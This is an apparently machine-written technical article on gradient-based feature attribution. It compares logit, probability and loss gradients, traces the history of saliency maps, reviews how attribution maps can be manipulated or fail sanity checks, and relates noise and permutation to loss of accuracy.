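| Logit | Probability of class 1 | Factor for the probability gradient | Factor for the loss gradient, label 1 | Factor for the loss gradient, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.269 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.993 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.993 | 0.007 |

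The probability gradient is tiny whenever the model is confident, but the loss gradient is tiny only when the model is also right. So the factor relating the two gradients determines which inputs count most in an average over a dataset, although it can't change the ranking of features within one input.

### When the loss gradient vanishes

If the house had sold for exactly 280, the error would be zero, and so would the loss gradient for both features. But the fit would still depend on both features. If the area were set to zero, the model would predict 0, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 78,400. A feature can therefore be important to the model's accuracy even when its loss gradient is zero because the prediction is already correct.

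Cross-entropy gets close to zero but never reaches it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that loss gradients for very confident predictions are so small that noise from training can easily outweigh them.

Researchers met this problem in the 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky wanted to find out which units of a small network mattered most, so that they could remove the rest. They defined a unit's relevance as the rise in the network's error when the unit is removed, and estimated it with a derivative of the error. In one test, a network with four on/off inputs, A to D, had to turn its output on when A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One internal unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. By Mozer and Smolensky's count, the rule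 unit handled 15 of the 16 cases, but with squared error its estimated relevance was 0.029, slightly below the exception unit's 0.033. The network learned the exception last, and by then its errors on the other 15 cases were close to zero, which made the derivatives for those cases small too.

When Mozer and Smolensky switched to absolute error, the scores became 1.49 and 0.17. The derivative of the absolute error is 1 or −1 no matter how small the error is, so well-learned cases are not down-weighted.

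Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe the same problem in language models. They trained a model on invented facts, then used gradients to trace its answers back to the documents that taught it those facts. These gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not its inputs, but the same chain rule applies. For a word to which the model gives probability p, the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The factor 1 − p makes the gradient nearly zero for the words the model has learned best, which are often the words that state the fact. In one setting, the simplest tracing method found 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document, it found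 all of them.

Both remedies have a drawback for measuring performance. In the two-class example, the gradient of the negative log-odds of the true class is the logit gradient, with its sign flipped if the label is 1. Like the gradient of absolute error, it keeps the direction of the error and discards its size, so the label affects only the sign.

In the other direction, if the gradient of the prediction is exactly zero, the gradient of the loss is also zero for any loss with a finite slope at that prediction. For example, the earlier model that returns the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ predicts 1 at (1, 1), where its gradient is (0, 0). If the true answer is 5, the squared error is 16, but the loss gradient is still (0, 0). The loss gradient therefore has the prediction gradient's saturation problem in addition to its own vanishing problem.

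### A nudge is not a contribution

Like the prediction gradient, the loss gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Two features can have loss gradients of the same sign even though one makes the prediction more accurate and the other less accurate.

For a house whose area is 1 standard deviation above average, whose age is average, and whose random number is 0.5, the three-column model predicts 300 + 60 + 20 = 380. If the house sold for 360, the price based on its area and age alone, the squared error is 400 and the loss gradient is 2 × 20 × (60, −20, 40), or (2,400, −800, 1,600).

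| Feature | Loss gradient | Change in squared error if the feature is set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2,400 | +1,200 |
| Age | −800 | 0 |
| Random numbers | 1,600 | −400 |

The loss has a positive derivative with respect to both area and the random column, because the prediction is too high and raising either feature would push it higher. But without the information about area, the model would predict 320 and its squared error would rise to 1,600. Without the random column, it would predict 360 and be exactly right. The two derivatives therefore have the same sign even though area improves this prediction and the random column makes it worse.

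Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value doesn't fix this. For area, the product is 2,400 × 1, which suggests that setting area to its average would lower the squared error by 2,400. A small decrease in area would reduce the error, but a large one takes the prediction past the true price, where the error grows again. The prediction in this model is linear, so the problem comes entirely from the curvature of the loss.

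### Several classes

With three or more classes, the loss depends on several logits at once. Write fₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

ℓ = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The derivative of the last term is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. So

∇ℓ = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) ∇fₖ

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss gradient is now a mixture of the gradients of all the logits, and it no longer has to point along any one of them.

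Suppose a classifier chooses between greyhound, whippet and tabby cat, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It uses two features, slenderness and body size. The gradient of the greyhound logit is (3, 1) and the gradient of the whippet logit is (3, −1), because both breeds are slender but whippets are smaller. Neither feature affects the cat logit.

| Quantity differentiated | Slenderness | Body size |
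|---|---|---|
| Greyhound logit | 3 | 1 |
| Loss, if the animal is a greyhound | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Loss, if it is a whippet | −0.27 | 1.42 |
| Loss, if it is a cat | 2.73 | 0.42 |

Slenderness ranks first for the greyhound logit, but body size ranks first for the loss if the animal is a greyhound. The model gives 91% of the probability to the two slender breeds, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which of the two it is, and slenderness doesn't distinguish them. The ranking for the loss can now also change with the true label. If the animal is a cat, slenderness ranks first because it is the main reason for the mistake.

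The probability of the true class is also a prediction, but its gradient is −p_y times the loss gradient, so the two always rank features the same way. The logit's ranking differs because the logit takes no account of the other classes. This is also why adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the probabilities or the loss.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that separates the loss gradient from the logit gradient. Wang and Wang (2022) had proposed subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients from the target class's, with more weight on likelier classes. By the formula above, this contrast is the loss gradient divided by −(1 − p_y) if the target is the true class. The reviewers took nine pretrained image classifiers and moved the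 pixels in small steps in the direction of each gradient's signs, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while following the plain logit gradient raised the logit. Calculus predicts that each gradient will change the quantity it came from, but the logit was a poor proxy for accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about which output to differentiate. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities. Its preliminary tests also tried the log probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed, and the results looked the same with few exceptions. This is expected, because the two gradients for a given image differ only by a scale factor. In contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that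 explaining logits was better for locating the relevant part of an image, and that the results of gradient methods fluctuated considerably between logits and probabilities. These findings may be compatible, since a dog's slenderness can be a good guide to where it is in the image without helping to identify its breed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still uses logits, differentiating the one for whichever class the model predicts.

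### Why this word and not that one?

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or word pieces, so each prediction has far more alternatives than a pet classifier's. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When they explained the choice of "barking" without comparing it to an alternative, the preceding word, "from", usually got the highest score. "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would support "crying" or "walking" just as well.

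Their contrastive gradient compares the chosen word, the target t, with one alternative, the foil f:

∇(score of t − score of f)

If the scores are logits, their difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and every other word in the vocabulary cancels out. One prediction can have many correct explanations, one for each foil. For example, the important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

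Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word that rules out "herself" is "teenagers". Contrastive scores picked out such words better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, giving 4,000 answers in all. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement is real but small, and when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students were right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive version.

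The grammar test compares the scores with what people know about English, but a model could get the grammar right by other means. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested contrastive scores against the model's behaviour instead. They masked the top-scoring words in a text and had a second model fill the gaps so as to change the first model's answer. Better scores should require masking fewer words. For film reviews, with one of their three editing models, they had to mask an average of 33.5% of the text using the contrastive gradient's length, 40.5% using gradient × input, 45.7% using Integrated Gradients, and 44.6% using random scores. Integrated Gradients used only five steps along its path, which is very few. For news articles in four categories, all the methods performed close to random.

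Contrastive gradients measure a feature's effect on the prediction when the analyst picks the foil freely, but they measure its effect on performance if one of the two words being compared is the correct one. For example, if a model has written "himself" where the text calls for "herself", the contrast between those words shows which parts of the text pushed the model towards its mistake. Yin and Neubig found that in errors of this sort, a gender-neutral name, or a name or pronoun of the other gender, had often influenced the model.

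### A loss without a true label

Some software computes the gradient of a loss without using the true labels. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), which presents a toolkit for explaining language-processing models, uses the model's own output as the label because the goal is to explain the model's prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does the same for the same reason.

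Using the model's predicted class in place of the true label is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but the result no longer measures performance. The loss becomes the negative log of the probability the model gives that class, so it measures the model's lack of confidence and can be computed even when the true label is unknown.

Substituting the predicted label for the true one changes nothing when the model is right. For an accurate model, the two versions therefore agree on most inputs, and a user may not notice which one the software computes. They differ when the model is wrong. In the two-class example, the model predicts class 1. If the true label is 0, the gradient is (−0.54, 0.27) with the predicted label and (1.46, −0.73) with the true label, so every sign is reversed. In the animal example, if a model mistakes a cat for a greyhound, body size ranks first with the predicted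 label and slenderness ranks first with the true label. Someone who used the predicted label to find out why the model failed would look at the wrong feature.

*Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994) compares two ways of scoring a network's inputs. Ruck's measure adds up the absolute derivatives of the network's outputs, and Priddy's adds up the absolute derivatives of the probability of error. Steppe shows that the two are exactly equal, because Priddy's measure uses the network's own estimate of the probability of error. That estimate is 1 minus the network's output for the class, and subtracting an output from 1 changes only the sign of its derivative. The estimate is a fair guide to performance if the outputs match the true class probabilities, but not if the network is overconfident. The measure doesn't use the true labels, so it can't detect overconfidence.

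### How "saliency" changed its meaning

The word "saliency" has referred to both effect on predictions and effect on performance. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla from around 1990 on shrinking neural networks, used the performance sense. It defined the saliency of a network weight as the change in the training objective caused by deleting that weight. The first derivative of the objective was not useful for estimating this change, because it is about zero when training stops. The paper instead used the second derivative h, and estimated the saliency of a weight u as hu²/2. In a network that read handwritten digits, Le Cun, Denker and Solla could delete about 60% of some 2,600 weights and retrain the rest with almost no loss of performance.

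Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, applied the idea to inputs and cited "Optimal Brain Damage" for the term "saliency". They also define an input's saliency by performance, as "the change in the cost-function when the i'th input channel is removed", ideally after retraining the network. They would have preferred to measure this change on new data, but they had too few examples to estimate it accurately, so they used the training error.

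Mørch and colleagues used two sets of 64 brain scans, each set containing eight scans of each of eight people. For the first set, which had 34,863 usable points per scan, a network predicted how often a person's eyes made quick jumps, and its map highlighted the visual cortex. Retraining a network for every point was impractical, so they approximated the change in the loss from its derivatives. The first-order part of their formula amounts to multiplying the loss gradient by the input's difference from the average scan, summing over the training examples, and reversing the sign. On this data, the first-order map looked almost identical to the map they got by removing each point without retraining. They found that the approximation was worse with fewer inputs, when each one matters more.

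So the first saliency maps were performance-based, at least on training data. The effect-based meaning is nearly as old, since Ruck's measure, which Steppe also calls a saliency, used only the network's outputs. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of these early methods, lists changes in the output and changes in the probability of error as alternatives within one "derivative-based" approach.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used the name "saliency map" for the gradient of a class score. "AllenNLP Interpret" and the 2020 paper on influence functions both credit the basic saliency method to them, but describe it as the gradient of the loss.

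## Can gradients change while predictions stay the same?

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can change the logit gradients by any amount.

### A function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret built their 2020 paper around this observation. Take any classifier and add the same function g(x) to each logit. In the softmax formula, every term above and below the fraction line gains the factor exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the accuracy stay exactly as they were, but the gradient of each logit becomes

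∇fₖ(x) + ∇g(x)

For example, suppose a classifier with two classes and two features, a and b, has the logits

f₁ = 3a + b
f₂ = 3a − b

The difference between them is 2b, so the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2b)), which does not depend on a. The table gives the gradients at an input where b is 0.5 and the probability of class 1 is 0.731.

| Quantity differentiated | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3 | 1 |
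| Logit of class 1, after subtracting 3a from both logits | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Loss, if the true class is 1 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Loss, if the true class is 2 | 0 | 1.46 |

In a saliency map of the class 1 logit, feature a ranks first, with three times the score of feature b. But changing a by any amount does not affect the model's decision, confidence or loss.

The 3 is a correct derivative, since raising a does raise the logit. But a single logit doesn't determine a prediction, so its gradient may measure neither a feature's effect on the decision nor its effect on performance. Probability and loss gradients avoid this problem because adding g doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. The gradient of the difference between two logits, such as Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient, also avoids it.

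Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a g into VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a photograph with a soccer ball, the logit heatmap moved from the ball to the top left corner, while the probability heatmap stayed where it was. Further training wouldn't undo the change, because g doesn't change the loss. They altered the network on purpose and tested it on only a few photographs, so the result isn't evidence that the problem is common in ordinary networks.

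### Why do logit gradients look sensible?

If logit gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that in ordinary networks they so often point at the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that they reflect an implicit model of what each class's inputs look like. Suppose that exp(fₖ(x)), divided by a constant, is the probability density of drawing an example that has input x and class k. Bayes' rule then turns these densities into class probabilities, and the formula that results is softmax. If the classes are equally common,

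∇fₖ(x) = ∇ log p(x | k)

where p(x | k) is the density of inputs within class k. The logit gradient is then the direction in which the input becomes more typical of its class fastest. Adding g changes how common the implicit model takes an input to be overall, but not which class it assigns. In the example above, the term 3a means that inputs with a high value of a are more common in both classes.

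To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks to have better or worse implicit densities, and checked whether the gradients improved or deteriorated too. They improved the density with score matching, a training penalty that pulls the gradient of the model's log density towards that of the real data. In practice, the penalty lowers the logits of noisy copies of an image relative to those of the original, and keeps the gradient at the original small. They made the density worse with a reversed penalty, "anti-score-matching". They also trained a network whose only penalty was on large gradients.

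All four networks were 18-layer ResNets that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. To assess the implicit densities, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs, followed each network's logit gradients to increase the logits, and tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
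|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

They then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in each photograph with the photograph's average colour, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good. The score-matched and gradient-penalty networks kept their accuracy best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But a network might also do well on this test just because it tolerates missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the gradients of all four networks to choose pixels to remove for the standard network. Its accuracy fell less when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched or gradient-penalty network than when they were chosen using its own.

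Score matching lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the main experiment. A search over its settings found a better compromise, with 75.37% accuracy and 85.64% of the generated images recognised.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't distinguish it well from the simpler hypothesis that smoother networks have better gradients. The penalty on large gradients, which doesn't explicitly model the data, did better than score matching in the main experiment. The standard network also assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit model of the data was poor. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce a good implicit density. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

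### Loss gradients are not unique either

Using gradients of the loss instead removes the problem of the shared function. But Srinivas and Fleuret show in a supplement that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the loss can change its gradients substantially while barely changing its values.

Gradients can also differ between models that make identical predictions on real data. Suppose a table lists each house's area twice, as x₁ and x₂. The models 3x₁, 3x₂ and 103x₁ − 100x₂ then predict the same price for every house, but their gradients are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (103, −100). Their loss gradients differ in the same way for any house whose price they predict wrongly. Each gradient describes its own model correctly, because the models would predict different prices if x₁ and x₂ differed, but the two values are equal for every real house.

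*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes the general argument that a model's gradients can change while its predictions on real data stay the same. Real inputs, such as photographs, occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Fixing a function's values on that surface doesn't constrain its derivatives at right angles to the surface. Someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature could therefore train a replacement that makes the same predictions on real data but has more innocent-looking gradients.

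### Small changes to the input

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradients of the same model can also differ greatly between two almost identical inputs. This can happen even if the model's prediction is the same for both. For example, a model that returns the larger of two features predicts 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces that meet at kinks like the one between these two points.

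Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether attribution maps can change while predictions stay the same, using 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whether the map came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Changes chosen to disturb the map altered it far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to disturb.

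For a small change e to the input, the change in the gradient is approximately

∇f(x + e) − ∇f(x) ≈ He

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. In a curved model with many features, tiny changes add up. If a model depends on a weighted sum of p features, with equal weights whose squares add up to 1, moving every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by ε√p. That is 1.4ε for two features but about 390ε for the 150,000 features of a colour photograph.

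This calculation alone doesn't explain why the ranking changes, because in a model with a single weighted sum, all the derivatives grow or shrink by the same factor, and the prediction changes too. Networks with more layers have many such sums, and Ghorbani and colleagues show that in these networks the direction that disturbs the gradient most can differ from the one that disturbs the prediction most.

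Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the maps match targets they chose. For example, they adjusted a photograph of a dog until its map looked like the map of a cat, while penalising any change in the network's output. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods. No classification changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

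Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs that get the same prediction form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. If a small step along the surface changes the gradient's direction drastically, the surface must bend sharply there. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface

If a model returns the larger of two features, the inputs for which it predicts 1 form a right-angled corner. The gradient's direction changes by 90 degrees from one side of the corner to the other.

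Ghorbani and colleagues say that none of this makes the maps false. Each map correctly gives the model's sensitivity at its own input, and the instability is a property of the network. But a correct map of one scan is of little use to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy if an indistinguishable scan has a different map.

### Noise-like gradients in deep networks

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that gradients at different inputs become less alike as networks get deeper. They built small networks with one input and one output and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring values were similar. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, with neighbouring values unrelated.

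The derivative is a sum over the paths from input to output that run only through active ReLUs. At a typical input, half the ReLUs in a layer are active, and a quarter are active at both of two typical inputs. Each layer therefore halves the share of the first input's active paths that are also active at the second. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, make the correlation fall considerably more slowly. With a standard rescaling step as well, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L.

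The analysis applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. It also concerns typical pairs of inputs, not photographs that differ by a few brightness levels. So it shows how depth can produce noise-like gradients, but not how noisy a trained classifier's gradients are.

Recent work has not settled what the noise is. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) still cites as an established finding that gradient noise grows with network depth. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or a limitation of the attribution method. The derivative is exact, so "noise" here can only mean detail irrelevant to larger changes in the input.

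### What smoothing repairs

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input. This gives the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose prediction at each input is the average of the original predictions around it. In the model that returns the larger feature, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The two inputs now get nearly the same explanation, which correctly shows that both features matter nearby. However, the scores no longer describe the original model's response to the smallest changes.

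Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar result by replacing each ReLU with softplus, only when computing the explanation. Softplus has a rounded bend where ReLU has a kink, and a rounder bend lowers their bound on how far the gradient can turn. Enough rounding recovered the original maps from the manipulated photographs, as did enough SmoothGrad noise. The softplus version needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each. Both are much harder to manipulate than plain gradients, though an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still try.

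Smoothing does not remove the effect of a function added to every logit. For f₁ = 3a + b, SmoothGrad returns (3, 1), the same as the plain gradient. Smoothing may also blur a map's details. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) derives that noise in the input of a convolutional network shifts the attribution map spatially, and an average of shifted maps is less sharp than any one of them.

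Stable attributions aren't necessarily accurate either. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six recent image classifiers, including three transformers. Under the worst of 50 random perturbations per image, SmoothGrad's maps changed 5 to 17 times less than Integrated Gradients' maps. Relative to the size of the map, however, SmoothGrad was more stable on only four of the six networks. It also came last of six methods on every network in a test that reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence rises.

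Myana and colleagues propose a method that adds up the changes in the prediction along a path and divides each change among the features, with weights that stay close to equal unless some gradients stand out. It was by far the most stable of the six methods, and about as good as the strongest alternative on the pixel tests. They caution that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

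Other methods smooth the network itself. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound on how much the gradient can change in a one-layer model, and this bound is proportional to the curvature of the activation function. The paper combines adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, with a layer that blurs the network's feature maps. Plain-gradient maps became more stable under random noise, and 65 people rated the smoothed maps as more trustworthy. But accuracy on one set of photographs fell from 96.3% to 66.6%, and on a measure that compares changes in the map with changes in the logits, the ordinary network remained the most stable on all three datasets. So in 2026, methods that stabilize gradients still either reduce accuracy or describe the original model less closely.

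### Maps that ignore the model

A method that drew the same map for every model would be stable but useless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps from some popular methods changed little when they destroyed what a network had learned.

One test replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input in 17 stages. A second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them. The new network reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

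Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients, sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, which gives clean, sharp pictures. It failed because its maps barely changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

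For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the answer depended on how one compared the maps. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible many stages later. That outline came from the input. Black pixels with a value of zero always score zero, so if the input shows an object on a black background, even a random gradient produces a picture of the object. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, reports that only two methods passed in full and that visual impressions and similarity measures sometimes disagreed.

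Plain gradients can show edges in an untrained network too. In a network with one layer of 3 × 3 filters, a pixel's derivative depends only on which of the surrounding units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an even patch of sky and changes where the sky meets a roof, so the gradient can show that edge.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what the tests show about particular methods. Maps of two different models may look alike because of the task, for example if each picture contains only one object worth highlighting. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case and passed the modified tests, as plain gradients did. The paper agrees that an explanation must depend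 on the model, but argues that these tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients. The two sets of results are compatible if Guided Backpropagation responds to which object a network uses but also produces convincing edges when the network uses nothing in particular.

Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that the classifier's maps changed considerably when its weights were randomized.

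However, a gradient can pass even when it doesn't reflect a feature's effect on the prediction. The logit gradient (3, 1) passes because new weights would give new derivatives, but a is irrelevant to the prediction. The test with shuffled labels shows that the gradient depends on what the network learned, whether that was a useful pattern or a list of memorised labels. It doesn't show that gradients measure a feature's effect on performance.

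### Shifted inputs

Changing how the data are recorded can also change an explanation without changing any prediction. Suppose a model prices houses at 3 thousand dollars per square metre, and the data are then changed to record each house's area minus 80 square metres. Adding a constant 240 thousand dollars to the model's output offsets this exactly. For a house of 100 square metres, the prediction is still 300 thousand dollars and the gradient is still 3, but gradient × input falls from 300 to 60.

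Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, did this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The plain-gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but the maps from gradient × input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed. With a black image as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same, because black shifted along with the other pixel values. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the map. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method they applied it to.

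The result for Integrated Gradients comes from the choice of baseline. If the analyst adds the same pattern to the baseline as to the images, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the attribution scores. Plain gradients avoid this problem because they have no baseline, but they still depend on the features' units.

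## Can gradients be averaged into a measure of what each feature adds to accuracy?

A gradient describes a model at one input, while accuracy is measured over a set of examples. Averaging the loss gradient over those examples doesn't reliably measure what each feature adds to accuracy, because for the best possible model under squared error, the average is zero for every feature, however useful the feature is.

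### Why the obvious average fails

With squared error, the loss gradient for feature i is 2(f(x) − y) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The best possible predictor returns the average true answer for each input, so its errors at any given x average to zero. Because ∂f/∂xᵢ is the same for all examples with that x, the average loss gradient at x is also zero.

For the houses with a column of random numbers, the best model is 300 + 60 × area − 20 × age. It predicts 360 for a house of average age whose area is 1 standard deviation above the mean. Suppose half of these houses sell for 340 and half for 380. The loss gradient for area is 2,400 for the first half and −2,400 for the second, so it averages to zero even though area is the most useful column. For the model that also adds 40 × random, the loss gradient averages to zero for all three columns too, because the model's errors on new houses average to zero.

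Multiplying each loss gradient by the feature's value doesn't help, since the value is also the same for all examples at a given x. Given enough data and the best predictor, the scores from the first-order formula that Mørch and colleagues used on brain scans would therefore shrink to zero, and any measure of a feature's contribution to accuracy would have to come entirely from the second-order terms.

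Averaging the absolute values of the loss gradients prevents cancellation but brings back the old ranking. In a linear model, each feature's average is the size of its coefficient times twice the model's average absolute error. The random column again ranks second, ahead of age, and every score rises as the model gets worse.

### A little noise

Squaring the prediction gradient before averaging works better. The reason follows from Bishop (1995), *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, which showed that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs during training is equivalent to penalising large derivatives. The same calculation shows how much noise in a single feature increases a trained model's loss.

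Add noise ε to feature i, with mean 0 and variance s², drawn independently of everything else. Write d for the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x and c for the second derivative. For small noise, the prediction becomes

f(x) + εd + ½ε²c

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise, so that ε becomes 0 and ε² becomes s². Ignoring higher powers of ε,

rise in squared error ≈ s² × [d² + (f(x) − y) × c]

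If the model's errors average zero at each x, the term with the second derivative drops out in the average over examples. That leaves

rise in average squared error ≈ s² × E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]

where E means the average over the data. The individual errors may be large, as Bishop points out, so long as they cancel at each x.

The right-hand side contains no labels. It is the mean squared prediction gradient, an effect-based quantity, and here it also measures a loss of accuracy. For the best house model, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to area raises the mean squared error by 0.01 × 3,600 = 36, and adding the same noise to age raises it by 4.

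A more general identity explains why the labels disappear. Let x̃ be a disturbed copy of x, where the disturbance takes no account of the true answer. If the model's errors average zero at each x, then

E[(f(x̃) − y)²] − E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x̃) − f(x))²]

This holds exactly for disturbances of any size. If a model is right on average, changing its predictions in this way lowers its accuracy by the average square of the change. For the best predictor, a feature's effect on predictions and its effect on performance are therefore the same, as long as both are measured by disturbing inputs.

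Most models are not the best predictor. Suppose a model predicts x², but the true answers average x² + 5, and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second-derivative term is no longer zero, and the formula gives a change of s² × (4 − 10), so noise with a variance of 0.01 lowers the squared error by about 0.06. The error falls because the noise raises the average prediction, which was too low.

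The random column shows a different limitation. The house model that uses it is linear, so the second derivative is zero and the noise formula holds. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the random column raises the error by 16, because the model multiplies the noise by 40. The same noise in age raises the error by 4. But the random column was already making predictions worse without the added noise. The mean squared gradient measures how much accuracy the model would lose if a column were slightly corrupted, which is useful to know about a faulty sensor, but not how much accuracy the column provides.

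Bishop also worked out the case of cross-entropy. In terms of the logit z and the probability p of class 1, his result becomes

rise in average loss ≈ ½s² × E[p(1 − p)(∂z/∂xᵢ)²]

The logit gradient now has a weight of p(1 − p), the same factor that turns it into a probability gradient. This weight is tiny when the model is confident, so logit gradients at confident predictions hardly matter for accuracy, provided the confidence is justified.

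### Shuffling as a large disturbance

Permutation importance shuffles a feature without regard to the true answer, so the identity applies to it too. For the best predictor, the rise in squared error from shuffling a feature equals the average squared change in the prediction.

If the features are independent, shuffling replaces feature i with a fresh draw from the same distribution while the others stay fixed. The squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity averages twice its variance. So

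permutation importance = 2Vᵢ, where Vᵢ = E[Var(f given all the other features)]

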